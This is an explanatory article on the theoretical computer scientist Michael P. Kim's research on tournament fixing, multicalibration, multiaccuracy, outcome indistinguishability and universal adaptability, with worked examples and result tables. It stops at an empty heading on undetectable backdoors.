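# Michael P. Kim: career and research, from a Stanford doctorate to the Cornell computer science faculty

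## Stanford: early work on algorithms and the turn to fair prediction

Michael P. Kim is a theoretical computer scientist who works on algorithms that make predictions about people. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 2020 and then held a fellowship at the Miller Institute for Basic Research in Science at UC Berkeley, where the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser hosted him. Cornell's college of computing and information science recruited him in 2023. The doctorate and fellowship appear in the speaker's biography in UChicago CS's *Foundations for Responsible Machine Learning* (2023), and his recruitment appears in a Cornell release published in India Education Diary as *11 new faculty to join Cornell Ann S. Bowers College of CIS*.

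Kim was in Stanford's computer science department by 2015. His adviser was Omer Reingold, who works on complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or randomness a computation needs. Gregory Valiant and James Zou were on the committee for his 2020 thesis, *A complexity-theoretic perspective on fairness*. He began working on fairness only after a few years. The online bibliography *Michael P. Kim* lists at least 30 papers up to 2025, and the first two are about rigging sports tournaments.

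### Fixing a tournament

In a single-elimination tournament players meet in pairs, the losers go home, and the winners keep meeting until one is left. With n players this takes n − 1 matches, far fewer than a round robin, but the winner can depend heavily on the draw. The tournament fixing problem imagines an organiser who knows, for every pair of players, which of the two would win, and who also has a favourite. Is there a draw that gives the favourite the title? (The same question comes up in elections that put candidates against each other two at a time, where the person who sets the order is the organiser.)

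Four players are enough to see it. Say that Ada beats Ben and Dan but loses to Cleo. Ben beats Cleo, Cleo beats Dan, and Dan beats Ben. Only three different draws exist:

| First round | Final | Champion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada–Ben, Cleo–Dan | Ada–Cleo | Cleo |
| Ada–Cleo, Ben–Dan | Cleo–Dan | Cleo |
| Ada–Dan, Ben–Cleo | Ada–Ben | Ada |

An organiser who wants Ada to win picks the third draw, in which Ben eliminates the only player Ada cannot beat. Ben and Dan cannot win under any draw, because the champion has to win two matches and each of them can beat only one opponent.

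Trying every draw quickly becomes impractical, since eight players have 315 possible draws and sixteen have more than 638 million. Haris Aziz and colleagues had already proved the problem NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for every case would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that look intractable. The remaining question was for which favourites a winning draw is easy to find.

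Ada is an easy case. She is a "king", meaning that she beats every other player either directly or through somebody she beats, and the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams had shown in 2010 that a king who beats at least half the field always has a winning draw. *Fixing Tournaments for Kings, Chokers, and More*, a 2015 paper that Kim and Williams wrote when both were at Stanford, proved that finding a winning draw remains NP-hard for a king who beats a quarter of the players.

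The proof is a nice piece of construction. Take a tournament of n players that is already hard to fix for some player v, and hide it inside a field of 4n. The new favourite beats v and loses to everyone else in the old field. Now add 2n − 1 bullies, who beat everybody except one special newcomer, and let that newcomer lose to nobody but the favourite. Somebody has to get rid of the bullies and only the special newcomer can do it, so he and they must fill one half of the draw and he must come out of it into the final. The other half holds the favourite, the n old players and n − 1 weak newcomers whom she can beat. Since v is the only old player she can beat, v has to win the entire old tournament first and then lose to her in the semi-final. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the new favourite can win would also know whether v could have won the old tournament, and that was the hard question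 to begin with. (The favourite really is a king, because she beats the special newcomer and he beats everyone else.)

Several other relaxations also leave the problem hard. One concerns a "3-king", a player who can be linked to every other player by a chain of at most three wins. Deciding whether she can win the tournament is hard even if she beats half the field. Bribery also helps surprisingly little. A champion wins log n matches (logarithm to base 2), so an organiser who can pay log n players to lose can make anyone champion. With only (1 − ε) log n bribes, for any fixed ε > 0, deciding whether the favourite can win is again NP-hard.

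Kim and Williams gave conditions under which a 3-king can always win. She must beat at least a third of the field. The players who beat her are split into a near tier, who each lose to someone she beats, and a far tier, who don't. Nobody in the near tier may beat more players than she does, and each far-tier player must be matched with a different near-tier player who beats him. Playing those matches in the first round eliminates the far tier, and she continues as an ordinary king. Kim and Williams also found a faster exact method for counting the draws that a given player wins. Its running time is about 2ⁿ, compared with about 2.83ⁿ for the previous best. For 32 players, that is roughly 65,000 times faster, ignoring smaller factors.

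The sequel, *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2016), loosened the conditions that guarantee a king a winning draw. It divides the players who beat the king into three groups. The first must be smaller than the set of players the king beats. Everyone in the second must lose to at least log n of the players the king beats, and nobody in the third may beat more opponents than the king does. If such a split exists, the king has a winning draw and an algorithm finds it quickly. Earlier theorems had required one or another of these conditions to hold for nearly everyone. The proof constructs a first round whose survivors satisfy the same conditions, then repeats the process.

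The 2016 paper's most striking theorem assumes that n players have a true ranking and that the weaker player wins each match with probability p. If p is at least a constant times (ln n)/n, then with high probability every player, even the worst, has a winning draw. The draw for the worst player puts her in the weaker half, which she can win with the help of some stronger players moved there because they lose to her. Another strong player she beats wins the other half and meets her in the final. The bound on p cannot be much lower, because she must win log n matches to take the title.

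It is unclear how far this result applies to real competitions, because the theorem requires a constant of at least 64. With the constant at 64, a tournament of 1,024 players needs an upset rate of about 43%, and one of 128 players needs a probability above 1, which is impossible. The constant is probably an artefact of the proof, but as stated the theorem covers only very large tournaments. It still supports Kim and colleagues' view that worst-case hardness is poor protection against a crooked organiser, since the hard cases are carefully constructed and ordinary noise tends to produce easy ones.

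While at Stanford, Kim also co-wrote a paper outside fairness, *On Estimating Edit Distance* (Charikar, Geri et al., 2018). It studies the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The paper shows that any algorithm that estimates this number can also be used to find a near-minimal list of the edits, with a modest loss of accuracy and a modest increase in running time.

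### Scores, averages and the people inside them

In 2017 Kim turned to fair prediction, a problem where even the right definition was in dispute. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), written with Reingold, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson of Stanford and Guy Rothblum of the Weizmann Institute, introduced multicalibration, which later became the subject of his thesis. The paper begins with a bank that wants to know how likely each applicant is to repay a mortgage. The bank uses a *predictor*, a function that gives each individual a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

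It is hard to say when a single prediction of this kind is wrong. An applicant with a score of 0.7 either repays or defaults, and neither event refutes the score. Predictions become testable in bulk, and the usual test is *calibration*: among people given the score v, a fraction v should have the outcome. Writing p(x) for the score of person x, and y for the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), the condition is

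$$\Pr[\,y = 1 \mid p(x) = v\,] = v \quad \text{for every score } v.$$

In practice, this only has to hold up to a small error. Weather forecasters have long held themselves to the same standard, that it should rain on about 80% of the days when they forecast an 80% chance of rain.

Calibration can also be a fairness condition, if it is required separately for groups such as men and women. It is then one of the *group fairness* conditions, which compare statistics across a few large groups. Statistical parity, another such condition, requires that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Balance requires that people who turn out to have the outcome got the same average score in every group, and likewise for people who turn out not to have it. An auditor can check all three with simple calculations on the decisions or scores, the outcomes and the group labels.

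These conditions conflict, however. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities over ten winter days. The forecast is an 80% chance of rain every day in city A and 20% every day in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but fail balance badly, since A's two sunny days had a forecast of 80% rain and B's eight sunny days had 20%. The mayor of A might complain that her sunny days were just as sunny as B's, but nobody could have identified them in advance. Earlier work had proved that, outside degenerate cases, no predictor can satisfy both calibration and balance.

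The more serious problem is that group conditions guarantee little to any individual. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, gives a small hiring example in which the selection rate is 0.33 for both men and women, so statistical parity holds exactly. In pairwise comparisons, though, one of the men fares worse than several women by more than the difference in their records can justify.

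Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors had made this objection in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), with examples in which parity holds but the result is still blatantly unfair to an individual. They proposed *individual fairness* instead, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar with respect to the task. They assume a metric that assigns a distance to every pair of people, and require that the difference in how two people are treated never exceed the distance between them. If the metric places two applicants 0.05 apart, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most five percentage points. This protects everyone, including people who belong to none of the groups listed in advance.

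*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) counts choosing the metric as a practical difficulty of the approach, because someone has to define similarity for each context, and what counts as similar in one may not in another. The natural metric for the bank, the difference between two applicants' true probabilities of repaying, is circular because those probabilities are what the bank set out to estimate. Kim's *A complexity-theoretic perspective on fairness* describes the alternative, group notions of fairness, as "tractable" but offering only "marginal protections".

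Calibration across a whole population can give little protection to groups within it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 500 of them would repay, and the predictor gives everyone a score of 0.5. The predictor is perfectly calibrated. But suppose 200 of the applicants belong to a group in which 70% would repay (140 people), while 45% of the other 800 would (360 people). The score is then 20 percentage points too low for the 200 and 5 points too high for the 800. Calibration depends only on the total, where the two errors cancel (200 × 0.20 = 800 × 0.05 = 40 people). A bank that lends at scores of 0.6 and above would reject all 1,000 applicants, including the 200 whose repayment rate is above its threshold.

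Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe how a learning algorithm can harm people without anyone intending it, even when the training data are unbiased. The algorithm focuses on cases where the returns are larger and gives everyone in a poorer community the same low score, which hurts the members who would have repaid a loan.

Checking calibration by sex may not help either. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are 500 men and 500 women, and the group of 200 contains 100 of each. If 70 of the men in the group and 180 of the men outside it would repay, that makes 250 of the 500 men. The same number of women would repay, so the score of 0.5 is calibrated for both sexes. An auditor has to look at the group of 200 separately to find the problem, and those applicants might be people with short credit histories and steady jobs, a category that isn't on any list of protected groups.

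Correcting their score to 0.7 may not be enough. The 200 could consist of 100 people with a true rate of 90% and 100 with a rate of 50%, and the new score would hide that difference. Requiring accuracy for smaller and smaller groups eventually means requiring the correct probability for every person, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out no algorithm can learn from a small sample of outcomes.

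## Multicalibration and the doctoral thesis, 2017 to 2020

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid that impossible demand by fixing a large collection of groups in advance and asking for calibration inside every one of them. The groups may overlap. Write C for the collection and α for a small permitted error, such as 0.05. A predictor p is *multicalibrated* if, for every group S in C and every score v,

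$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x \in S,\ p(x) = v\,] - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha .$$

The full definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because nobody can check a score that only two or three members receive. A predictor that gives all 1,000 loan applicants a score of 0.5 fails the definition if C contains a group of 200 applicants of whom 70% repay.

The choice of C therefore matters a great deal, and the paper bases this choice on complexity theory. C should contain every group whose members an efficient computation can pick out from the available data, such as groups defined by a small decision tree or by a combination of four attributes. Nobody has to identify the vulnerable groups beforehand. With 50 yes-or-no attributes there are about 3.7 million four-attribute groups, but the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of that number, about 15. If C contained every possible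 subset of 1,000 people, the logarithm would be about 693, and the learner would need data on much of the population.

The restriction is also less limiting than it might seem, because if no efficient computation can identify a group's members, no efficient learner could have corrected that group's scores anyway.

### Correcting one slice at a time

The algorithm starts from a crude predictor, such as 0.5 for everyone. It searches for a group in C and a score v such that the outcome rate among the group's members with that score differs noticeably from v. It then changes only those members' scores to the actual rate. It repeats this with the new scores until it finds no more such differences.

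Suppose that C contains the group of 200, the other 800 applicants, and a group of 300 self-employed applicants that overlaps both. In the group of 200, the 100 who are self-employed repay at a rate of 90% and the other 100 at 50%. Among the other 800, the 200 who are self-employed repay at 60% and the remaining 600 at 40%.

| Step | Whose scores change | People | Old score | New score | Fall in squared distance |
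| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The group of 200 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.0080 |
| 2 | The other 800 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | Self-employed people at 0.70 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | Self-employed people at 0.45 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.0045 |
| 5 | Members of the 200 still at 0.70 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0040 |
| 6 | Members of the 800 still at 0.45 | 600 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.0015 |

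After step 1, the average score in the group of 200 matched the repayment rate of 0.70. Step 3 raises it to 0.80. Step 5 corrects this error, but with millions of overlapping groups, the corrections might conceivably keep undoing one another forever.

The last column rules that out. It tracks the squared distance to the truth, meaning the average over all applicants of the squared difference between a person's score and her true probability p\*. Nobody knows the true probabilities, yet the effect of a correction on this distance is easy to calculate. Take a slice that makes up a fraction w of the population and has score v and a true average of v + δ. Moving its score to v + δ changes the distance by

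$$w\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v+\delta-p^*)^2-(v-p^*)^2\bigr] = w\,(-2\delta^2+\delta^2) = -w\,\delta^2 .$$

The distance falls by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008 for the group of 200 and by 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002 for the other 800, so the first two steps together remove 0.010. Even a correction that makes another group's average less accurate brings the predictor as a whole closer to the truth. The distance starts at 0.25 or less, since no probability is more than 0.5 away from 0.5, and it can't fall below zero. If the algorithm ignores gaps under 0.05 and slices under 1% of the population, each step removes at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 steps, however many groups C contains. This assumes exact measurements; sampling error raises the bound somewhat.

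The finished predictor is therefore a limited list of corrections, however complicated the true probabilities are. Running the procedure on an existing model also doesn't increase its squared error. Parity conditions, by contrast, can force a model away from the best available predictions.

Each search depends on the corrections before it, so an algorithm that keeps reusing the same sample will eventually start correcting chance patterns. Fresh data at every step would solve this but would require much more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use techniques from differential privacy, which add a little noise to each answer so that the sample can be reused safely.

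The other difficulty is the search, because checking groups one at a time is impractical when C is very large. The paper uses an *agnostic learner*, an algorithm that finds the rule in a given class that best fits the data, even when no rule fits perfectly. The learner receives the people with score v, each labelled with the difference between outcome and score, and searches C for the rule that best tracks those differences. A weak learner is enough, meaning one that only has to find a rule noticeably better than chance when a good one exists.

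Conversely, an algorithm that produces multicalibrated predictors for C can be used to build a weak agnostic learner for C. If membership of some group in C is informative about the outcome, a predictor with the right average in that group must reflect some of that information. The two problems are therefore about equally hard. Multicalibration can draw on existing learning algorithms, but it is intractable in the worst case for any class on which agnostic learning is intractable. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018 under a new title, *Multicalibration*.

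### Individual fairness from a sample of pairs

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum used the same device on individual fairness, which requires a distance for every pair of people. Even the bank's 1,000 applicants make 499,500 pairs. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, a 2018 conference paper, suppose instead that a panel of experts judges a small random sample of pairs. Such a sample can't guarantee fair treatment for each pair, so their condition, *metric multifairness*, concerns averages over sets of pairs. For every set S in a rich collection,

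$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim S}\,|f(x)-f(x')| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim S}\,d(x,x') + \tau ,$$

where f(x) is the treatment of person x on a scale from −1 to 1, d is the distance and τ is a small allowance.

The collection has to be rich for the same reason as before. Suppose distance is the difference in adjusted credit scores, and population P has better credit on average than population Q. If the collection only compares P with Q as wholes, a lender can favour everyone in P, including the unqualified, over the qualified members of Q. A richer collection also pairs qualified people in P with qualified people in Q. The distances between them are small, so the lender has to treat both groups alike.

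This guarantee gives individuals some protection. If the distances in a set average 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the differences in treatment average at most 0.05, and no more than a quarter of the pairs can differ by over 0.2, though that quarter could still fare badly. Experts still have to judge similarity, but only for a sample of pairs, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of sets. The distances can follow any pattern, including one that no algorithm could learn. At each step, the learning procedure moves towards fairness if it finds a violated condition and towards accuracy otherwise. An agnostic learner is again used to find the violations.

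### Multiaccuracy on faces, incomes and disease

In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) tried a weaker condition than multicalibration on real data. Multiaccuracy requires the predictor's average error to be near zero in every group, but not at each score. In the group of 200, a predictor could give 0.9 to the 100 people who repay at 50% and 0.5 to the 100 who repay at 90%. Its average prediction would be the correct 0.7, so it would pass unless C also contained one of the halves.

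Kim and colleagues started from *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Error rates for dark-skinned women and light-skinned men differed by as much as 34 percentage points. Customers usually can't retrain such a system, but Kim and colleagues' method needs only its outputs and a small labelled sample. A simple "auditor" model is trained to predict where the system errs, and the method adjusts the outputs accordingly. These two steps repeat until the auditor can no longer predict any errors.

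They trained a classifier on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, where it reached 98.4% accuracy, and then corrected it on two other sets of faces. One, LFW+a, was 79% male and 95% non-black. The other, PPB, came from *Gender Shades* and was far more balanced, but had only 855 faces for auditing and 415 for testing. The auditor received no information about race or skin colour. The table gives error rates in per cent and includes, for comparison, the results of retraining the classifier's last two layers.

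| Test set | Group | Original | After multiaccuracy | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFW+a | Women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a | Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| LFW+a | Men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| PPB | Women | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| PPB | Dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| PPB | Men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The gains for women are large, although the PPB figure for dark-skinned women is based on only 88 people, among whom mistakes fell from about 35 to 11. Error rates for men rose on both sets. The paper's "do-no-harm" theorem only limits a group's new error to three times the old one plus an allowance, and on LFW+a the men's error rate more than quadrupled. Kim and colleagues report that overall error on that set fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but their own rates for men and women imply about 4.9%, a much smaller improvement.

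Retraining gave lower overall error on both sets, but it needs access to the model's internals, and it lost its advantage when the audit sample was very small. The auditor was also useful for diagnosis. In its first round on PPB, it responded most strongly to pictures of women and least to pictures of men in suits. In the second round, it singled out dark-skinned women.

In two further tests, the better-served groups did not lose accuracy. The first used census records to predict who earned over $50,000, with an audit sample of 3,017 people. The overall error fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, and it fell for every group of race and sex, though only from 4.8% to 4.5% for Black women. The second used real medical records with an invented disease added, and the error for older women fell from 36.8% to 26.5%. Separate models trained for each group on the same small samples performed slightly worse overall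 than the original model.

### Rankings and the thesis

In the 2019 paper *Learning from Outcomes*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues studied how to rank people by their chance of success when the data record only who succeeded and who didn't. A university with 1,000 places, for example, cares more about the order of its applicants than their scores. Because a person's rank depends on everybody else's scores, a predictor can be exactly right about a group and still rank its members wrongly. Suppose everyone in group S has a one-in-three chance of graduating, while half the applicants outside S are certain to graduate and the other half are certain to fail. A predictor that correctly gives everyone in S a score of 1/3 but gives everyone else 1/2 ranks every member of S below people who are certain to fail.

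The paper's first condition, *domination-compatibility*, addresses a complaint that a rejected group might make. Group S *dominates* group T in a ranking if their members can be paired off so that each member of S ranks above her partner in T. A ranking is domination-compatible if, whenever S dominates T, the members of S succeed at least as often as those of T, up to a small error. An auditor can check this from outcomes alone. The second condition, *evidence-consistency*, requires a single set of scores that produces the ranking and has the correct average in every group in C. It implies domination-compatibility, with twice the permitted error.

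Neither condition is enough by itself. Suppose that members of S succeed 80% of the time and everyone else 50% of the time. A dishonest ranker gives each member of S the correct score of 0.8 and flips a coin for everyone else, assigning 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The scores pass because the coin flips average out in any large group fixed beforehand. Yet about half of the people outside S now rank above everyone in S, even though they succeed only 50% of the time. The auditor misses this because the coin flips determine who is in that half, so it wasn't a group fixed beforehand.

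Dwork and colleagues fix this by adding the ranking's own levels to the collection, along with the part of every group that falls at each level. The two conditions then become equivalent, and they also match multicalibration, which divides every group by score in the same way. A multicalibrated predictor always produces a ranking that satisfies them. Conversely, assigning the right average score to each level of such a ranking gives an approximately multicalibrated predictor.

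Kim's 2020 thesis, *A complexity-theoretic perspective on fairness*, makes this equivalence its second main subject, after the reduction from multicalibration to agnostic learning. The 2019 paper already contained the central theorems, so on this subject the thesis mostly adds interpretation. The equivalence gives applicants a reason to care about multicalibration, which otherwise looks like a technical condition on probabilities. If a ranking fails the test, it places one identifiable set of people above another identifiable set with a better record.

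The guarantee is still limited by the data. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a poor school that offers no advanced courses. Its most able students cannot show that they would do well in such courses, and no algorithm can extract information that the data don't contain.

### Does the correction help in practice?

Ordinary models may not need correcting for multicalibration. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. Models that were well calibrated to begin with tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too. On the tabular data, correcting simple neural networks did not improve calibration in the worst-off group. Older methods such as Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to everybody's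 scores, sometimes did nearly as well. The multicalibration algorithms were also sensitive to their settings and prone to overfitting, and any data set aside for them was unavailable for training. They were more useful for models with poor initial calibration and for large vision and language models.

This is a serious objection to routine use, but it has less force against the 2017 idea itself. That idea was to protect millions of groups that nobody has listed, while Hansen and colleagues checked at most 20, chosen by hand. They point out that any imperfect predictor fails on some group, even if that group is just the people it gets wrong. Whether a model is "already multicalibrated" therefore depends on which groups are checked.

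The main evidence on the other side comes from Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the company runs on hundreds of models that together make more than a million predictions a second. The method trains decision trees to predict outcomes from a person's features and the existing model's score. Each branch can isolate a group within a range of scores, so no one has to specify the groups. The method repeats this with the corrected scores until performance on held-out data stops improving. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

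Small groups often look miscalibrated by chance, so Okati, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, developed a metric that gives less weight to groups with noisy data. In tests covering a very large set of groups, MCGrad reduced the error on this metric by an average of 56% across eleven public datasets. The 2017 algorithm reduced it by only 1.4% and increased it on four datasets, but achieved a 36% reduction when tested on short lists of groups that it received in advance. These tests all started from logistic regression, a simple model that leaves plenty of error to correct, so they don't contradict Hansen and colleagues' results for neural networks.

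The production results are more convincing. In live trials on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, the MCGrad version did significantly better on 24, and Meta adopted it for those. In a separate offline evaluation of 120 production models, log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, improved for 88.7%. The median reduction in log loss was a modest 1.4%, but the median calibration error fell by more than half. A second round with 65 models gave similar results, but at the unfavourable end (the 90th percentile) log loss rose by 1.75% and calibration error by 26%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data.

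These production figures all measure a model's performance over its whole population. They are good evidence that multicalibration can improve commercial predictions, but Tax and colleagues give no production error rates for separate groups, and multicalibration was invented to address errors within such groups.

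## The Miller fellowship at Berkeley: outcome indistinguishability and undetectable backdoors

After Stanford, Kim went to UC Berkeley on a Miller fellowship. The Miller Institute (2025) offers these three-year posts to scientists who have recently finished a doctorate or are about to. It chooses eight to ten fellows a year across all the sciences, according to *Postdoctoral Fellowship Opportunities*, a guide for applicants. Kim thanked the institute for its support in a 2020 paper and was still a fellow in March 2023, according to Princeton University's *CITP Seminar* (2023), so he probably served close to the full term. His host, Shafi Goldwasser, had helped develop the mathematical foundations of cryptography in the 1980s. Cryptographers often judge a system by whether an opponent with limited computing power could tell its output from random noise, and Kim's first major paper at Berkeley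 applied a similar standard to predictions.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Suppose a program gives a cancer patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. Her outcome will happen only once, so it's unclear what the 70% refers to. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, a paper for the 2021 Symposium on Theory of Computing, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) consider two answers. The number might be the survival rate among patients of her type, which makes sense if the program uses only her age and the shape of her tumour. But if it uses her whole genome, she is the only patient of her type. Or the number might refer to a true probability that Nature assigned her before drawing the outcome. But outcomes alone can't show whether Nature's probabilities are fractions or all zeros and ones.

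The paper therefore asks whether anyone could prove the predictor wrong. It compares two worlds that contain the same people. In the real world, each person has the outcome that actually occurred. In the simulated world, a coin toss weighted by the predictor's score decides the outcome, so someone with a score of 0.7 survives with probability 0.7. A *distinguisher* is an efficient test that receives a person and an outcome from one of the two worlds and answers 0 or 1. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) if, for every distinguisher A in a chosen class,

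$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where y is the real outcome, ỹ is the simulated one and ε is a small allowance. Answering 1 doesn't mean that the predictor passes. All that matters is that the answer 1 comes up about equally often in both worlds.

In the example of the 1,000 loan applicants, suppose the predictor gives everyone 0.5 and a distinguisher answers 1 when the applicant belongs to the group of 200 and repaid. In the real world, 140 applicants fit that description, so the distinguisher answers 1 with probability 0.14. In the simulated world, the probability is 0.10. Dividing the gap of 0.04 by the group's share of the population (0.2) gives 0.2, which is the error in the group's average score.

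A predictor can satisfy OI and still be far from the truth. Suppose half the applicants are certain to repay and half are certain to default, but no efficient computation can tell which are which. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 is then wrong by 0.5 for each person, yet no efficient test can refute the scores. Dwork and colleagues see this as a limit on science as well as on lending, because observation alone can't always distinguish a complicated deterministic law from a simple random model.

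The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the distinguishers can learn about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts survival, and define four levels of access. In the table, s is the size of the largest distinguisher, q is the number of queries it makes, and d is the number of bits describing a patient. The sizes omit constant factors, including those in the exponents.

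| Access | What the board receives | Matching condition | Size of predictor that suffices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Patient files with outcomes | Multiaccuracy | $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sample | The files, plus each patient's score | Multicalibration | $s/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Oracle | The above, plus scores for any other patients it asks about | None | $s\cdot q^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ |
| Code | The program itself | None | $d^{\,2^{1/\varepsilon^2}}$ |

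A distinguisher with access to the scores can detect errors that the earlier test misses. In the earlier example, the predictor gave 0.9 to the 100 people in the group who repay at 50%, and 0.5 to the 100 who repay at 90%. Without the scores, the test finds 140 repayments in both the real and simulated worlds. With them, a distinguisher can output 1 only when a person is in the group, scored 0.9 and repaid, which happens with probability 0.05 in the real world and 0.09 in the simulated one.

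The algorithm that builds these predictors works like the one for multicalibration, except that it corrects the scores whenever a distinguisher can tell the worlds apart. It stops after roughly 1/ε² rounds. At the oracle level, the distinguishers query the predictor, but the final predictor doesn't exist yet, so Dwork and colleagues let them query the current draft. This makes the predictor much larger, because each new draft has to contain a copy of the previous one for every query. With ten queries per round, twenty rounds would produce about 10²⁰ copies of the first draft.

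A better algorithm probably can't avoid an increase of this kind. The argument uses cliques, groups of people in a network who all know one another. Counting the cliques of size k among n people appears to take time that grows like n raised to a multiple of k, although nobody has proved it. Dwork and colleagues invent a population in several parts. In the first part each outcome encodes an answer about cliques of three, in the second an answer about cliques of four, and so on. A quick distinguisher can't count cliques of four from scratch, but it can query the predictor about cliques of three and work out the answer from the replies. To pass a series of these quick tests, the predictor has to solve the hardest problem in the population.

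In cryptography and complexity theory, fooling a limited observer normally takes only somewhat more computing power than the observer has, but here the predictor may need vastly more. A second proof reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption, but only for a much smaller ε and for a population that no efficient process could generate.

Dwork and colleagues draw the political conclusion that if courts use risk scores, auditors should be able to query the program, not just see a file of its past predictions. The theorem supports the claim that queries allow stronger tests. It gives little indication of how much more an auditor would find in practice, because the population in the proof is artificial and there is no particular reason to think real defendants resemble it.

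Like multicalibration, even the strongest level is limited by the data that describe each person. If better data become available, the algorithm can resume from the existing predictor with distinguishers that use them, and this can again lead to large changes only a limited number of times.

### Universal adaptability

Kim's next paper with Goldwasser applied multicalibration, an idea from fairness research, to statistics. A study at one hospital may give the wrong answer for another because their patients differ. The usual remedy is *propensity scoring*. An analyst estimates how likely a person with given characteristics is to come from the study (the source) rather than the population of interest (the target), then reweights the study to resemble the target. If over-65s make up half of the source but a quarter of the target, each older patient counts for 0.5 and each younger one for 1.5.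 Every new target requires new weights.

In *Universal adaptability*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2022, Kim and Kern, with co-authors including Reingold and the survey researcher Frauke Kreuter, asked whether one predictor could serve every target. The analyst would train it on the source alone, then average its predictions over the people in any target. The researchers call a predictor *universally adaptable* if the resulting error is never much worse than that of propensity scoring.

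The proof of their main theorem rests on a short identity. Let e(x) be the probability that a person with characteristics x comes from the source, assuming equal numbers from each population. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\,y-p(x)\,]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\!\left[\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}\,\bigl(y-p(x)\bigr)\right].$$

The left side is the error in the target. The right side is the predictor's average error over a reweighted source, a group in which some people count for more than others. If the collection C contains all the weightings that an analyst might have used, a predictor that is accurate on average over each of them is accurate in every corresponding target. Multiaccuracy is enough for this, although the paper calls the condition multicalibration. The argument also assumes, as propensity scoring does, that people with the same characteristics have the same chance of the outcome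 in both populations.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys already linked to death records. They used the source, NHANES (20,050 adults), to estimate how many people in the target, NHIS (19,738 adults), died within 15 years. The source sample was older and much less white, and its death rate was 27.7%, compared with 17.6% in the target. The table shows the size of each method's error in percentage points. The last two columns are for a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) before and after correction.

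| Target group | Actual death rate (%) | Source average | One propensity model | Separate propensity models | Random forest | Corrected forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 16.48 | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
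| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Ages 75 and over | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

The corrected forest had a smaller error than the single propensity model in nine of the paper's twelve subgroups, and a smaller error than the separate models in seven. That is a good result for a method that never saw the target during training. Much of the improvement came from the forest itself, though, which had already cut the overall error from 10.1 points to 1.1. The correction then reduced the error in eleven subgroups and increased it in one, people aged 75 and over. For the youngest adults, the corrected forest was still less accurate than the plain source average. A hybrid that trained a forest on reweighted data had the smallest overall error, 0.35 points, but it needs a new model for each target.

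The second experiment used Pew Research Center surveys about voting in the 2014 midterm election, with 31,319 online volunteers as the source. Kim and colleagues created artificial targets that differed increasingly from the source. Standard propensity scoring stayed close to the truth on average, but its estimates varied widely. A forest corrected with a simple linear auditor had low error and varied less. When they used decision trees as the auditor, the forest worked for shifts that followed a decision tree but did badly on the others. The method is therefore "universal" only for targets that the chosen collection can describe, and the analyst has to choose that collection before seeing the targets.

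### Undetectable backdoors

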